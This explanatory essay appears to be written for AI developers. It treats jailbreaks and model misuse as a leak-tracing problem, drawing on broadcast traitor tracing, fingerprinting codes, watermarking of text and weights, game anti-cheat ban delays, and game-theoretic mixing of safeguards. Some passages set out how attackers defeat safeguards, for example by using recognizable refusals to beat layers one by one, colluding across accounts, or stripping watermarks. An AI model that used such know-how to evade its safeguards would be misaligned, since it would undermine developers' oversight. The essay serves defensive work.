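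Most serious misuse probably requires both tailored advice and continued access to the model. Someone using a model to attack a computer network needs advice that fits what they find there, and has to keep going back for more. If the developer repairs the safeguard partway through, the attacker, like DirecTV's pirates, is left with old material that doesn't help with the next step. Renewing safeguards can interrupt a long effort like this, but if a short answer is dangerous by itself, the safeguard has to block it the first time anyone asks.

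## Tracing a leaked exploit to its source

Renewing a protection stops a leaked key from working, but whoever leaked it can leak the next one too. Traitor tracing aims to find that person. The distributor gives each user a slightly different key or copy, so a leaked one reveals whose it was. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) introduced the idea for broadcasts and databases that only authorized users should be able to open. In the paper, a traitor is a legitimate user who helps build a pirate decoder, a device or program that unlocks the material for people who haven't paid.

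A broadcaster could give every customer a separate key, but it would then have to send the secret that unlocks each program once per customer. If all customers share one key, a single message is enough, but a leaked key could have come from any of them. Chor and his colleagues found an efficient scheme between these two extremes.

Suppose a broadcaster has a million customers and expects at most three of them to conspire. It makes 120 rows of 12 keys and gives each customer one random key from every row. To send a program, it splits the unlocking secret into 120 pieces, one per row, and encrypts each piece separately under each of the 12 keys in its row. That takes 1,440 encrypted pieces instead of a million. Every customer can recover all the pieces, and two customers almost never have the same combination of keys.

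A pirate decoder needs a key from every row too. If three traitors supplied its 120 keys, at least one of them supplied 40 or more. An innocent customer has the same key as the decoder in about one row in 12, or ten rows on average, and the chance that any of the million matches it in 40 rows is less than one in ten million. The broadcaster can therefore accuse whoever has the most matches. (The 120 and the 12 come from a rule that Blayer and Tassa give in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*. For c traitors, n customers and a chance ε of a mistake, it calls for 4c·log₂(n/ε)/3 rows of 4c keys.)

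The broadcaster has to keep secret which keys each customer has. Otherwise, the traitors could choose keys for the decoder that resembled an innocent customer's set.

Naor and Pinkas, in *Threshold Traitor Tracing*, greatly reduced the number of encrypted keys a broadcaster must send by not tracing unreliable decoders. If a decoder fails in one minute out of ten, few people will pay for it, so the broadcaster doesn't need to trace it. For a million customers and up to 1,000 traitors, the best earlier scheme sent over 21 million encrypted keys with each message. One of Naor and Pinkas's schemes sent 64,500 and could trace any decoder that worked more than three quarters of the time, but each customer had to store 10,000 keys instead of 496.

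The broadcaster can work out which keys are inside the decoder without opening it, by feeding it test messages and observing the responses. This works only if the device doesn't destroy itself when it detects the test.

### Colluders who compare copies

Marked keys don't help identify a traitor who unlocks a film and passes on the film itself. For that, the distributor has to mark the content, which is called fingerprinting. The distributor can cut a film into short segments, make two almost identical versions of each, and give each customer a different sequence of versions. If the versions are labeled 0 and 1, each customer's sequence is a codeword.

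Customers can defeat a simple code by colluding. Suppose Alice's copy reads 0011 and Bob's reads 0101. By comparing copies, they see that the second and third segments differ, and they can mix the two copies to produce 0111. If that is Carol's codeword, the distributor will accuse Carol. But Alice and Bob can't change the marks in the first and last segments, because their copies agree there and they can't tell that those segments are marked. Fingerprinting codes rely on this limit, known as the marking condition.

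Dan Boneh and James Shaw used it in the 1990s to design codes that survive collusion. Their basic code for four users looks like this:

| | Block A | Block B | Block C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| User 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| User 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| User 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each block stands for many segments, which the distributor scatters through the film in a secret random order. Only user 3 has different marks in blocks B and C, so a coalition without user 3 can't tell the segments of those two blocks apart and must treat them alike, apart from chance. If the leaked film has version 1 in 20% of block B and 80% of block C, user 3 must have taken part. The distributor can identify user 2 in the same way from blocks A and B. Only user 1 can supply version 1 in block A, and only user 4 can supply version 0 in block C.

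This code works against any number of colluders, but its length grows with the cube of the number of users, so it is far too long for a million customers. Boneh and Shaw combined it with the scheme of Chor and colleagues to get a code whose length depends mainly on the fourth power of the number of colluders.

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced this to the square and proved that no code can do better by more than a constant factor. For up to c colluders, his code has

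m = 100 × c² × ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

marks, where ε is the chance of accusing one particular innocent user and the brackets mean rounding up.

For each mark, the distributor secretly draws a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each user a 1 with that probability. When a copy leaks, the distributor scores each user on the marks where that copy has a 1. A user who has a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a user who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). If p is 0.1, a match gains 3 points and a mismatch loses a third of a point. An innocent user matches a tenth of the time, so their average score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The colluders accumulate points because wherever all their copies have a 1, the leaked copy must have one too.

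Suppose the distributor has a million customers, wants to withstand ten colluders, and accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of accusing anybody innocent. The chance for each customer then has to be a thousand million times smaller than certainty, or ε = 10⁻⁹. Its logarithm gives 20.7, which rounds up to 21, so

m = 100 × 10² × 21 = 210,000 marks.

With this code, the threshold for accusing a user is 4,200 points, and an innocent user's score has a standard deviation of at most about 460.

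*Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, by Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, reports that a typical system can reliably read about seven marks per minute of video. A two-hour film therefore holds 840 marks, and a code of 210,000 marks would fill 250 films. The paper shows that a code about five times shorter is usually good enough, which would fill 50 films. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, codes at least 16 times shorter than Tardos's worked, which would fill about 16 films or fewer. Going from a million customers to a billion adds only a third to the code's length, while doubling the number of colluders makes it four times as long.

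So the distributor can't expect to catch ten colluders from one film, but it can catch them if they keep leaking. In one example, Blayer and Tassa accept a 75% chance of identifying no one from each leak, so the scheme needs four leaks on average to identify a pirate. They allow a much smaller chance of accusing an innocent person.

### Tracing in AACS

AACS, the protection on Blu-ray and HD-DVD, was designed to trace leaks as well as revoke keys. If attackers run an online service that decrypts discs for the public, the AACS licensing authority can use the testing method that Naor and Pinkas describe, sending the service specially constructed requests to see which ones it can handle. Princeton CITP explains that the results are enough for the authority to blacklist the service from future discs without affecting anyone else's player. An attacker can respond by limiting who may use the service.

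If attackers publish only the keys to individual films, the authority has nothing to test. AACS has sequence keys for this case. The patent application *Renewable traitor tracing* (Jin, Lotspiech and Nin, 2007) describes an agency that assigns each player a set of these keys, preferably during manufacture, and assigns matching data to each title. A disc can then include several versions of certain scenes. Each player can unlock only one version of each scene, so the versions in a pirated film narrow the source to a group of players.

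If a film had eight such scenes with 16 versions each, there would be 16⁸ (about 4.3 billion) combinations, more than the number of device identities in AACS. If each scene lasted five seconds, the extra versions would add ten minutes of video to the disc. A single film could then identify one player working alone, but identifying colluding players would still take many films.

Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu argue in *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts* that tracing a pirated film is of little use unless the distributor can also revoke the leaker's keys. AACS had the only scheme they knew of that did both. The scheme's sequence keys did not yet seem to matter in January 2007, according to Freedom to Tinker (2007), the blog where Felten and Halderman wrote about AACS. There appears to be no public account since then of the AACS authority using them to catch a leaker.

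### Marking a model's text and weights

Language models normally pick each word partly at random. A developer can watermark a model's text by making some of this randomness depend on a secret key. The text still reads normally, but anyone with the key can detect a statistical pattern in it. Most watermarking systems can only show whether the model wrote a text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) presents one that can also identify the user the model wrote it for.

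One example is a scammer whose chatbot courts victims online and persuades them to send money. The victims won't check for watermarks, and if one messaging platform bans the bot, the scammer can move to another. But if the bot's messages identified the account that generated them, the developer could close the account or the police could investigate it.

The simplest method would be to give each user a separate key, but checking a text would then mean trying every key, and ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time. Cohen and colleagues instead give each user a codeword and make two keys for each position in it, one for 0 and one for 1. As the model writes, the system picks a random position for each block of text and marks the block with the key that matches the user's codeword at that position. Someone with the keys can then recover the codeword from a long enough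 text.

A 20-bit codeword can distinguish about a million users. The positions come up at random, so some repeat before others appear, and it takes about 200 blocks to have a 99.9% chance of seeing all 20. If a block were 100 words long, that would be 20,000 words, so a short answer wouldn't identify anyone.

If users may collude, the codeword has to come from a fingerprinting code. For ten colluders, even the shortest of the codes above has about 13,000 marks and would take roughly 10,000 blocks or more. Cohen and colleagues prove that in principle their system identifies at least one colluder and no innocent user, even after edits. The proof requires a watermark that nobody without the key can distinguish from ordinary text. With a weaker watermark, they can guarantee tracing only if the leaked text contains nearly everything the model wrote for the colluders.

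A watermark cannot mark text that the model has no freedom to vary, such as the Gettysburg Address when a user asks for it. Instructions for making something dangerous may also leave little freedom in the parts that matter, and an attacker can rewrite the rest. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge results showing that a determined and well-resourced attacker can remove watermarks, but they think it is still worthwhile to make removal harder.

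A developer who gives customers a model's weights can mark the copies, for example by training each customer's copy to give a particular odd answer to a secret question. If a stolen copy later appears behind a website, the developer can ask the question there without seeing the weights. But further training may erase the odd answer, and a filter can remove it. Several customers can also collude by comparing their copies' answers or averaging their weights. To withstand collusion, the developer would have to plant many questions and distribute them among customers according to a fingerprinting code.

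### Why a jailbreak has no mark

The defender produces keys, films, generated text and model weights, so it can mark them before they leak. A jailbreak contains no such mark because the attacker writes it.

Du and colleagues' planted suffixes are a partial exception, since an automated search might produce one that points to a particular customer's copy. They wouldn't help trace jailbreaks that people write in ordinary language.

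The developer can still learn something about a jailbreak's source from where it works. If safeguards vary between accounts, a prompt that an attacker fits to their own account may fail on others. The developer can test the leaked prompt on every variant, much as the broadcaster tests a pirate decoder. This can help trace the source only if the prompt succeeds on some variants and fails on others.

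Suppose a model's safeguards consist of 20 separate checks, each with two versions, and a request has to pass all 20. The developer assigns the versions to accounts at random. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, enough to distinguish about a million accounts.

When a jailbreak appears on a forum, the developer runs it against both versions of every check, which takes 40 tests. If it passes only one version of each check, only one account's combination fits. If it passes both versions of ten checks, those ten don't narrow the search, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 accounts remain. If it passes both versions of every check, it could have come from any account.

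The suspects are the accounts on which the jailbreak works. A prompt that works on 1% of a million accounts leaves 10,000 suspects, and the developer can trace a jailbreak to a single person only if it works for almost nobody else. So this method can't trace a universal jailbreak that also works on every variant, which is the kind that does the most damage when shared.

Attackers can also collude, or one attacker can open several accounts. Two random accounts have the same version of about ten of the 20 checks. A prompt that works on both accounts must pass both versions of the other ten, so at least about 1,000 suspects remain. With ten accounts, there is a 96% chance that no check has the same version on all of them, in which case a prompt that works on all ten works on everybody. The Tardos formula calls for 210,000 marks to withstand ten colluders, and no safeguard could have that many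 variations.

Even a longer code wouldn't be safe, because jailbreaks don't satisfy the marking condition. Film pirates leave a mark wherever their copies agree, since they don't know it is there. An attacker can erase the equivalent mark in a jailbreak by accident, by writing a more general prompt than necessary. Persona jailbreaks would probably lose their marks this way more often than ciphers, because they transfer between models far more often.

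The account may also not belong to the attacker. If a company runs a chatbot for thousands of customers through one account, the trace leads only to the company, and if the attacker used a stolen account, it leads only to the victim.

A developer that keeps records of requests can trace the exploit more directly by searching them for the account that first sent the prompt or a similar one. This fails if the developer has deleted the records or promised not to keep them, in which case variants might help. If the attacker practised on an imitation of the model, there is no record to find, and the prompt isn't fitted to any account's variant.

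Tracing by variants is more promising against someone who keeps supplying jailbreaks, such as a seller who must provide a new one after each repair. Suppose each of the seller's jailbreaks works on 1% of a million accounts, including the seller's own, and the developer randomly reassigns the versions between jailbreaks. The first jailbreak narrows the suspects to 10,000 accounts. Only about 100 innocent accounts among them will also be vulnerable to the second, and about one to all three. The seller can avoid being traced this way by changing accounts.

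### Deterrence, privacy and false accusation

Naor and Pinkas expected tracing to discourage people from helping pirates and to let the provider identify those who help, cut them off and take legal action against them. They add that pirates should find it hard to collect many keys if customers have to register and prove their identity. Identity checks matter for language models too, because someone who can open an account with a throwaway email address has little to lose if the developer traces it.

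Their survey also describes a deterrent that doesn't require tracing. Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor proposed putting private information, such as a credit card number, into each customer's key so that customers would be reluctant to share the key. The author of a jailbreak has no such reason to avoid sharing it.

A small error rate becomes more dangerous as a developer gains customers. A test with a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly accusing each innocent customer would accuse about 1,000 people out of a million. In the thought experiment, nearly every combination of versions belongs to a real account, so misreading one check would almost always implicate the wrong customer. If each check is read correctly 95% of the time, all 20 are read correctly only 36% of the time. The developer would have to repeat the checks, which is necessary anyway because language models' answers vary randomly.

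An accused customer would also find it hard to check the evidence. Naor and Pinkas discuss Birgit Pfitzmann's objection that a corrupt provider could build a decoder with an honest customer's keys, pretend to find it, and blame the customer. They reply that many providers could already do something similar, and there is little evidence that they have. Pfitzmann devised a scheme that prevents this, but it required heavy computation. *An Asymmetric Traceability Scheme for Copyright Protection without Trust Assumptions* describes another, which also keeps customers anonymous until someone finds their fingerprint in a pirate decoder. With safeguard variants, the developer chooses the versions, keeps the list and runs the tests. An outside auditor could repeat the tests, but would still depend on the developer's list.

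The user watermark raises the greatest privacy problem because it marks everything everyone writes with the model. The developer could identify an employee who used the model to draft a long anonymous complaint as easily as it could identify a scammer, and the employee couldn't tell that the mark was there. Variants reveal much less about honest users, since the developer learns something only when a jailbreak leaks. But requiring proof of identity to make tracing effective would take away everyone's anonymity to catch a few people.

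Tracing is more worthwhile for customers whom a developer has vetted for access to a model with looser safeguards, because the developer already knows who they are, a leak from them could do more harm, and there are fewer of them. With about 1,000 customers and 20 variations with two options each, the developer could choose combinations so that any two customers differed in at least six places. It could then identify the right customer even if two of the 20 checks were misread. A stolen account or a jailbreak that worked on every combination would still defeat this.

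## Delayed bans and withheld feedback

A defender who has identified an attacker doesn't have to act at once. Game companies often wait before banning players who use cheats, such as programs that show where opponents are hiding or aim a gun automatically. The player usually bought the cheat, and the company delays the ban to keep information from the person who wrote it.

Suppose a game's anti-cheat software recognizes a cheat by one of its 1,024 pieces of code and removes the player from the match as soon as it finds that piece. The cheat's author can run the program with half the pieces switched off. If the game removes them, the piece is in the half that was running; otherwise it is in the other half. Each run halves the number of possible pieces, so ten runs find the right one. The author then rewrites it, checks that the game no longer detects the cheat, and sells the update. They don't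 need to know how the anti-cheat software works, because they can work out what to change from its reactions.

### What the companies say they do

Riot Games, which publishes *League of Legends* and *Valorant*, runs an anti-cheat system called Vanguard. Before adding it to *League of Legends*, Riot explained that Vanguard blocks as many cheating methods as it can. But when blocking a cheat would make it too easy for the cheat's developer to work out how it was detected, Vanguard only records it and Riot bans the player later, so the bans should look arbitrary to the developer.

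Valve, which runs the Steam game store, has delayed bans as a matter of policy. According to its documentation for game developers, reproduced in *Goals and methodology*, one aim of Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) is to make it hard for cheaters to know whether Valve can detect a particular cheat. When VAC finds a cheat, it marks the account and enforces the ban a few days later. Valve also won't tell players which program caused their ban, according to Steam Support's *I've been VAC banned*. This matters because VAC identifies cheats by their signatures, according to Steam Support's *Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) System*, and a cheat author who knew which part of the program matched could change it.

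Valve doesn't always delay its response to cheating, though. According to *Valve Anti-Cheat*, a page on the Valve-hosted Valve Developer Community wiki, a newer system called VAC Live automatically cancels a *Counter-Strike 2* match when it detects a cheater.

Blizzard, the publisher of *World of Warcraft*, bans many accounts in batches known as ban waves. In a statement reproduced by Wowhead, a news site for the game's players, Blizzard said that it had closed or suspended over 74,000 accounts in a month, most for using software that plays the game automatically. It had applied the latest suspensions as a wave, but said that many others had gone out at night or on weekends. Blizzard did not say that it delayed bans to hide anything, and a wave can also result from a company applying a new detection method to everyone at once.

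### Forty weeks instead of twenty hours

Suppose a cheat's author must test 20 versions in turn, learning whether the company detects each one before writing the next. If each version takes an hour to write and test, and the game removes detected cheaters immediately, the search takes 20 hours. If the company instead bans detected accounts in fortnightly waves, each answer takes two weeks and the search takes 40 weeks. By then the company will probably have changed its anti-cheat software, so some of the early answers will be out of date.

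The author can recover much of this time by using several accounts. With three accounts, they can test the current version on one and use the other two to test the versions they would write next, one for each possible result. A single wave then gives two successive results. To get r results from one wave, the author needs 2ʳ − 1 accounts to cover every possible sequence.

| Accounts per wave | Successive answers per wave | Time for 20 answers | Accounts lost, at most |
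|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 weeks | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 weeks | 30 |
| 15 | 4 | 10 weeks | 75 |
| 31 | 5 | 8 weeks | 124 |
| 1,023 | 10 | 4 weeks | 2,046 |

Reducing the time from 40 weeks to eight takes about a hundred extra accounts, which is a small burden if accounts are free. A further reduction to four weeks takes nearly two thousand more.

The author needs far fewer accounts if no test depends on the result of another. Finding one piece of code among 1,024 takes ten accounts and one ban wave. The author numbers the pieces in binary, and the first account runs every piece whose first digit is 1, the second every piece whose second digit is 1, and so on. The banned accounts show which digits are 1 in the number of the piece that triggers the ban.

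Delay therefore works best when accounts are expensive. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos et al., 2024) found that *Overwatch 2* required a new phone number for each account. Some games also ban the computer, which they identify by the serial numbers of its parts, and Collins and colleagues argue that this makes testing possible attacks riskier.

Cheat sellers also learn from their customers. Most of the websites in the study had a status page showing whether each cheat was working or whether anti-cheat software had detected it. On one seller's chat server, the researchers counted 1,681 customers online at once. But if they all run the same version, the seller learns from their bans only whether that version was detected. To learn more from each ban wave, the seller would have to diversify the attack by giving different customers different versions.

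A company can make bans less informative to cheat developers by varying the delay. If it bans detected accounts in a wave on a fixed date, a version whose account survives has probably escaped detection. If it instead bans each detected account after a random wait averaging two weeks, with an equal chance of a ban every day, about 5% of detected accounts will still be open after six weeks. A developer who wants to be that sure of a version then has to wait six weeks, instead of the two weeks that a fixed delay of the same average length would require. The company could also never ban some detected accounts, but it would then be tolerating cheaters it knows about.

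Riot's delay is much shorter. In */dev*, a review of Vanguard's first three months in *League of Legends*, the developer who writes as mirageofpenguins reports that cheaters now last fewer than ten games before Riot bans them, down from more than 45 under the old system, and describes the remaining delay as "mostly deliberate". At half an hour per game and ten games per answer, 20 answers take about 100 hours of play, which is five times as long as with instant removal but far less than 40 weeks.

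Riot accepts this because it is balancing how many games a cheater plays before the ban against how many days a new cheat circulates before Riot can detect it. In mirageofpenguins' account, faster bans reduce the number of games but prompt cheat authors to update sooner, which increases the number of days.

### Cheaters who stay in the game

Delaying bans lets cheaters go on cheating. Suppose a new version of a cheat works for ten days before the company can detect it, and its author needs five days to repair it once the bans begin. With instant bans, the cheat works for ten days out of every 15, or 67% of the time. If the company waits another ten days before banning anyone, the cheat works for 20 days out of every 25, or 80%. The company has to develop a new detection about 15 times a year instead of 24, and each wave catches more customers, but honest players meet more cheaters.

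If the company can make the cheat useless during the ten days of waiting, the cheat works for only ten days out of 25, or 40%. Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, has tried to do this. Activision (2022) wrote that it wanted to keep detected cheaters in the game long enough to study them while reducing the harm they do to others. It uses a set of handicaps that it calls mitigations. One of them, Damage Shield, stops a cheater's shots from doing critical damage, so the cheater never scores a kill, according to PC Gamer's *Activision is tormenting Call of Duty cheaters in order to study them*. Another makes honest players invisible to the cheater, and a third takes away the cheater's weapons.

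According to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023), this provides data that helps the company detect other players with similar software, and it keeps cheaters "occupied, in the dark". It is doubtful that the crudest mitigations keep cheaters in the dark. A player whose bullets do no damage, or whose gun has vanished, knows within minutes that the game has caught them, and so does a cheat developer testing a new version. These mitigations protect honest players but reveal about as much as an instant ban.

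Hallucinations, another mitigation, are harder to notice. They are decoys that only flagged players can see, and each copies the movements of a real player in the match. They expose the same data that a cheat would read from a real opponent, so the cheat displays them as genuine. Activision can also test a suspicious player by placing a hidden decoy nearby. An honest player's software would give them no reason to react to it, so anyone who aims at the decoy is identified as a cheater. A cheat developer could eventually find a difference between decoys and real players, but would first have to suspect that some opponents are fake.

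Activision's Quicksand mitigation slowed cheaters down and sometimes swapped their controls. It worked well in testing, but Activision dropped it because enemies moving very slowly distracted honest players.

The company doesn't keep every detected cheater for study, and said later that year that it often removes cheaters as soon as they appear (Activision, 2023). Some suspects go into limited matchmaking, which restricts whom they play with. Players once had to guess whether this had happened to them, but Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) announced that the game now notifies them. The same update credited mitigations with catching over 55,000 cheaters off guard.

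### Evidence that it works

Collins and colleagues have the best independent data on how anti-cheat protection affects the market for cheats. They took 11 popular shooting games and ran 14 tests on each, such as changing the game's files or inserting code while it was running, to see whether the protection reacted. They ranked the games by the results, then compared the ranking with the prices of cheats on 21 websites and with 37 days of data from sellers' status pages.

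Games with stronger anti-cheat software had more expensive cheats (a correlation of 0.948) and cheats that worked less of the time (−0.765). Cheats for *Valorant*, which ranked first, worked 50% of the time on average, compared with 98% for *Battlefield 1*, which ranked last. A game's popularity had almost no relationship with the price of its cheats. With only 11 games, the correlation with working time could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9, but the correlation with price is strong even allowing for the small sample.

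These results support making cheats harder to write, but they don't show that delaying bans does so, because the researchers measured technical strength and never compared games that ban immediately with games that wait. Their method may even undervalue delay, because they usually gave each game two full matches to react, and a ban that came several days later could have looked like no reaction. They noted that some game companies deliberately delay punishment to hide what they have detected.

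The status pages show how quickly sellers respond to change. When *The Finals* released a small update, half of the monitored cheats for the game went down within a day. After a larger patch a few days later, which mentioned changes to the anti-cheat policy, five cheats went offline for two to seven days before coming back. The sellers probably needed about that long to find and fix the problem, and defenders withhold feedback to lengthen this period.

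The companies' own figures are harder to interpret. According to mirageofpenguins, Riot banned over 175,000 *League of Legends* accounts in the first three months of Vanguard, and the share of ranked games with at least one cheater fell to about one in 200. Riot attributes a large part of the immediate drop to Vanguard's blocking rather than its bans. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (March 2025) reported over 228,000 bans since the release of *Black Ops 6* and said that more than 20 cheat makers had gone out of business, but Activision had been acting against the cheat market in several ways at once.

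Open warnings can work too. In 2023 Activision announced that it could detect devices that plug into a console or computer and give the player an unfair advantage, and it warned their users. Use fell by 59% within two weeks, and 57% of the users it tracked did not use a device again. A warning seems to be enough for many casual cheaters, who have no interest in how the detection works. Activision also said that cheat makers began looking for ways around the detection as soon as it made the announcement.

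### What honest players pay

Each game of *League of Legends* has ten players, so a cheater who lasts ten games spoils them for up to 90 other people. Under the old system, which let cheaters play more than 45 games, the figure was over 400. If bans came in fortnightly waves, a cheater detected at a random moment would wait a week on average, and at five games a day would affect about 315 more people before being banned.

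Under Blizzard's *Actions Taken to Address Exploitative Gameplay*, *World of Warcraft* players complained that the company waited too long between ban waves, letting people who run automated accounts profit in the meantime. If an account earns more before it is banned than a replacement costs, its owner can treat the ban as a business expense. In remarks published by Wowhead, Blizzard's developers said that players may see more automated accounts after a wave because the owners are starting again with new ones.

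Withholding the reason for a ban hurts players who were banned by mistake. If Valve won't name the program that triggered a ban, an innocent player can't show that it was harmless. Steam Support says that Valve automatically removes bans it finds to be wrong, but the player can't do much to help it find them. In January 2026, after a VAC ban wave, some *Counter-Strike 2* players said they were innocent, including one of the creators of a map that Valve had just added to the game. PCGamesN, which reported their claims in *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players*, could not confirm them, and Valve had not commented when the article appeared. Windows Central reports that *Call of Duty*'s anti-cheat system has caught some honest players by accident.

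Riot puts its rate of mistaken bans below one in 10,000, which would be fewer than 18 of the 175,000. The figure counts only bans that Riot reversed, so it leaves out innocent players who couldn't convince the company.

### Refusals as feedback

When a language model refuses a request, the attacker learns within seconds that it was detected. An automated search can collect 20 such results in a few minutes, and a ban wave won't slow it down. The developer can't hide a successful attack either, because the harmful answer is what the attacker wants. At most, the developer can make each refusal less informative.

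Refusals help an attacker most when they reveal which safeguard blocked the request. Suppose a request has to pass three layers, each of which lets through one wording in 100, and the attacker can adjust the wording for one layer without upsetting the others. If each layer refuses in a recognizable way, the attacker can get past them one at a time, in about 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 attempts. If all refusals look the same, the attacker learns nothing until a wording passes all three, which takes about 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 attempts. At the one-in-1,000 risk of exclusion per attempt used earlier, an attacker has a 74% chance of lasting 300 attempts and practically no chance of lasting a million.

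Real layers overlap, so the gap would be smaller. Making refusals look identical is also difficult. A request that a filter stops before it reaches the model gets a quicker reply than one the model declines, and an answer that breaks off halfway was probably stopped by an output filter. The developer could make all refusals take equally long, but then honest users would also have to wait.

Uniform refusals also give honest users less help. A student whose chemistry question is refused would benefit from knowing whether a filter reacted to a single word or the model judged the whole request to be dangerous. The notice that Fable 5 users get when a classifier blocks a request helps them tell the difference, but it also informs attackers. This is similar to Activision's limited matchmaking with a notification.

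A developer could instead copy Hallucinations by having the model give a suspected attacker a convincing but useless answer. The attacker might not discover the trick until an experiment failed. But if the suspect was a student or a safety officer, the developer would have given an honest person false information about a dangerous substance, and that risk would make every answer harder to trust.

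### Bans that come after the answer

Developers can still delay action against accounts, which they may close after searching past traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports about accounts they have closed for misuse. Attackers can learn from these reports, in general terms, what investigators notice, but only after the accounts are closed.

Delay makes most sense against people who need a model's help over a long period. Suppose a scammer runs 40 accounts, each writing 50 messages a day to victims, and the developer discovers one of them. If it closes that account immediately, the scammer knows something about it looked suspicious and can change the other 39. If the developer watches for two weeks instead, it may find the others through shared payment details or similar messages and close all 40 together. The scammer then has to start again without knowing how the accounts were detected.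 During those two weeks, however, the accounts could send victims up to 28,000 more messages. The developer could reduce that number by slowing the accounts down or blocking the worst messages, though the scammer might notice.

Riot has gone further by infiltrating cheating groups. TechEdt's *How Riot Games is tackling the rise of video game cheaters* describes staff who stay undercover in them, sometimes for years, and even pass on information about the anti-cheat system to gain trust. They get early copies of new cheats, track who uses them, and ban the users once a cheat has spread. An AI developer could similarly watch the forums where people trade jailbreaks and let a shared prompt circulate for a few days to see who uses it.

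Delaying a response would be reckless if the prompt got the model to give instructions for a weapon. A game company that waits two weeks to ban a cheater allows some unfair matches, but a model developer that waits may have given out an answer it can't take back. When a single answer is enough to cause the harm, the developer has to block it immediately, even though the attacker learns from the refusal that the attempt failed. The developer can still avoid revealing whether it has linked the attempt to the attacker's other accounts.

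Delayed bans can also help an attacker who is searching for a jailbreak. In the earlier example, the developer closed accounts as soon as it caught an attacker, so someone who needed 2,000 attempts had a 14% chance of making them all. If the developer waited two weeks, an attacker who ran the whole search in one day would be certain to finish. A developer that delays bans therefore needs another way to slow rapid searches, such as a daily limit on blocked requests per account. With a limit of 20, the 2,000 attempts would take 100 days on one account, or ten days on ten accounts.

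## Choosing what to switch and how often: game-theoretic models

A developer with several variants has to decide how much to use each one and when to switch. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions like this, in which the best choice depends on what attackers will do and attackers will adjust to the choice.

Most of the models are leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games. The defender first commits to probabilities, such as using safeguard A for 30% of requests and safeguard B for the other 70%. The attacker sees the probabilities and picks the best attack against them, but can't see which safeguard will be drawn for a particular request. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) explains that models usually assume the attacker knows the probabilities because anyone who watches a system for long enough can estimate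 them, so a defense shouldn't depend on hiding them.

Suppose a network has ten computers worth attacking and the defender can afford to monitor three. If the defender always monitors the same three, an attacker who finds out which they are will attack one of the other seven. If the defender picks three at random every day, each computer has a 30% chance of being watched, and knowing this doesn't help the attacker avoid detection. Sengupta and colleagues compare such schemes to patrols at airports and wildlife sanctuaries. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026), which applies game-theoretic models like this to AI safety, cites their use at Los Angeles airport.

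### Two safeguards and three attacks

Suppose a developer has two safeguards and knows how often each of two attacks gets past them.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 80% | 10% |
| Attack 2 | 20% | 60% |

If the developer always uses A, the attacker chooses attack 1 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the developer always uses B, the attacker chooses attack 2 and succeeds 60% of the time. Now let p be the probability of using A. The attacks succeed with probability

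attack 1: 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

attack 2: 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p.

Raising p makes attack 1 stronger and attack 2 weaker. The attacker will use whichever is stronger, so the developer does best where the two are equally strong, at p = 5/11. Each attack then succeeds about 42% of the time. Using A nearly half the time lowers the attacker's success rate by 18 percentage points compared with always using B, even though A is the worse safeguard on its own.

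Many published defenses give every variant the same probability. An even split would do fairly well here, because the attacker's best result would be 45%. But if A were weak against both attacks, an even split would send half the requests to a bad safeguard for no benefit. Sengupta and colleagues think equal probabilities may be reasonable when the defender knows nothing about the attacks, but far from optimal when the defender has some idea of what attackers can do.

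If the attacker also has attack 3, which succeeds 50% of the time against both safeguards, the developer can't push the attacker's success rate below 50%, whatever probabilities it chooses. It can hold the rate to 50% by using safeguard A between 25% and 57% of the time.

Whatever mixture of variants the defender uses, an attack succeeds at least as often as it does against the variant that resists it best. That minimum is 10% for attack 1, 20% for attack 2 and 50% for attack 3. No mixture can keep the attacker's success rate below 50%, so the attack that transfers best limits what diversification can achieve.

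To get below 50%, the developer has to make attack 3 fail more often against at least one safeguard. Suppose the developer repairs only B, reducing attack 3's success there to 30%. At p = 5/11, attack 3 then succeeds 39% of the time, less than the other two attacks, and the attacker's best success rate returns to 42%.

*MTDeep* (2017) proposes switching among image classifiers. Switching is worthwhile when an attack on one classifier fails on the others, a property the paper calls "differential immunity." Sengupta and colleagues describe research that criticizes moving-target defenses for often assuming this property.

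### When the attacker knows more, or the defender less

An attacker who could tell which safeguard was in use would choose attack 1 against A and attack 2 against B. Under the 5/11 mixture, they would succeed

5/11 × 80% + 6/11 × 60% ≈ 69%

of the time. This is worse for the developer than always using B. The mixture helps only if the attacker identifies the safeguard less than two thirds of the time, so recognizable refusal messages could wipe out its advantage. The 42% also applies to a single attempt, and an attacker who can resend a prompt until the draw is favorable will do better.

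The developer also needs accurate estimates of the success rates. Suppose tests put attack 1's success rate against B at 10%, but a skilled attacker achieves 40%. The 5/11 mixture then lets through 58% of attacks, hardly better than the 60% for B alone. The best mixture for the true rates uses A only a quarter of the time and holds the attacker to 50%.

Even if the figures are correct, they cover only the listed attacks, so the calculated mixture is best only until somebody finds another one. A developer who commits to a mixture gives attackers a reason to look for an attack like attack 3, and they can do so by averaging over the random draws, as they do against randomized image classifiers.

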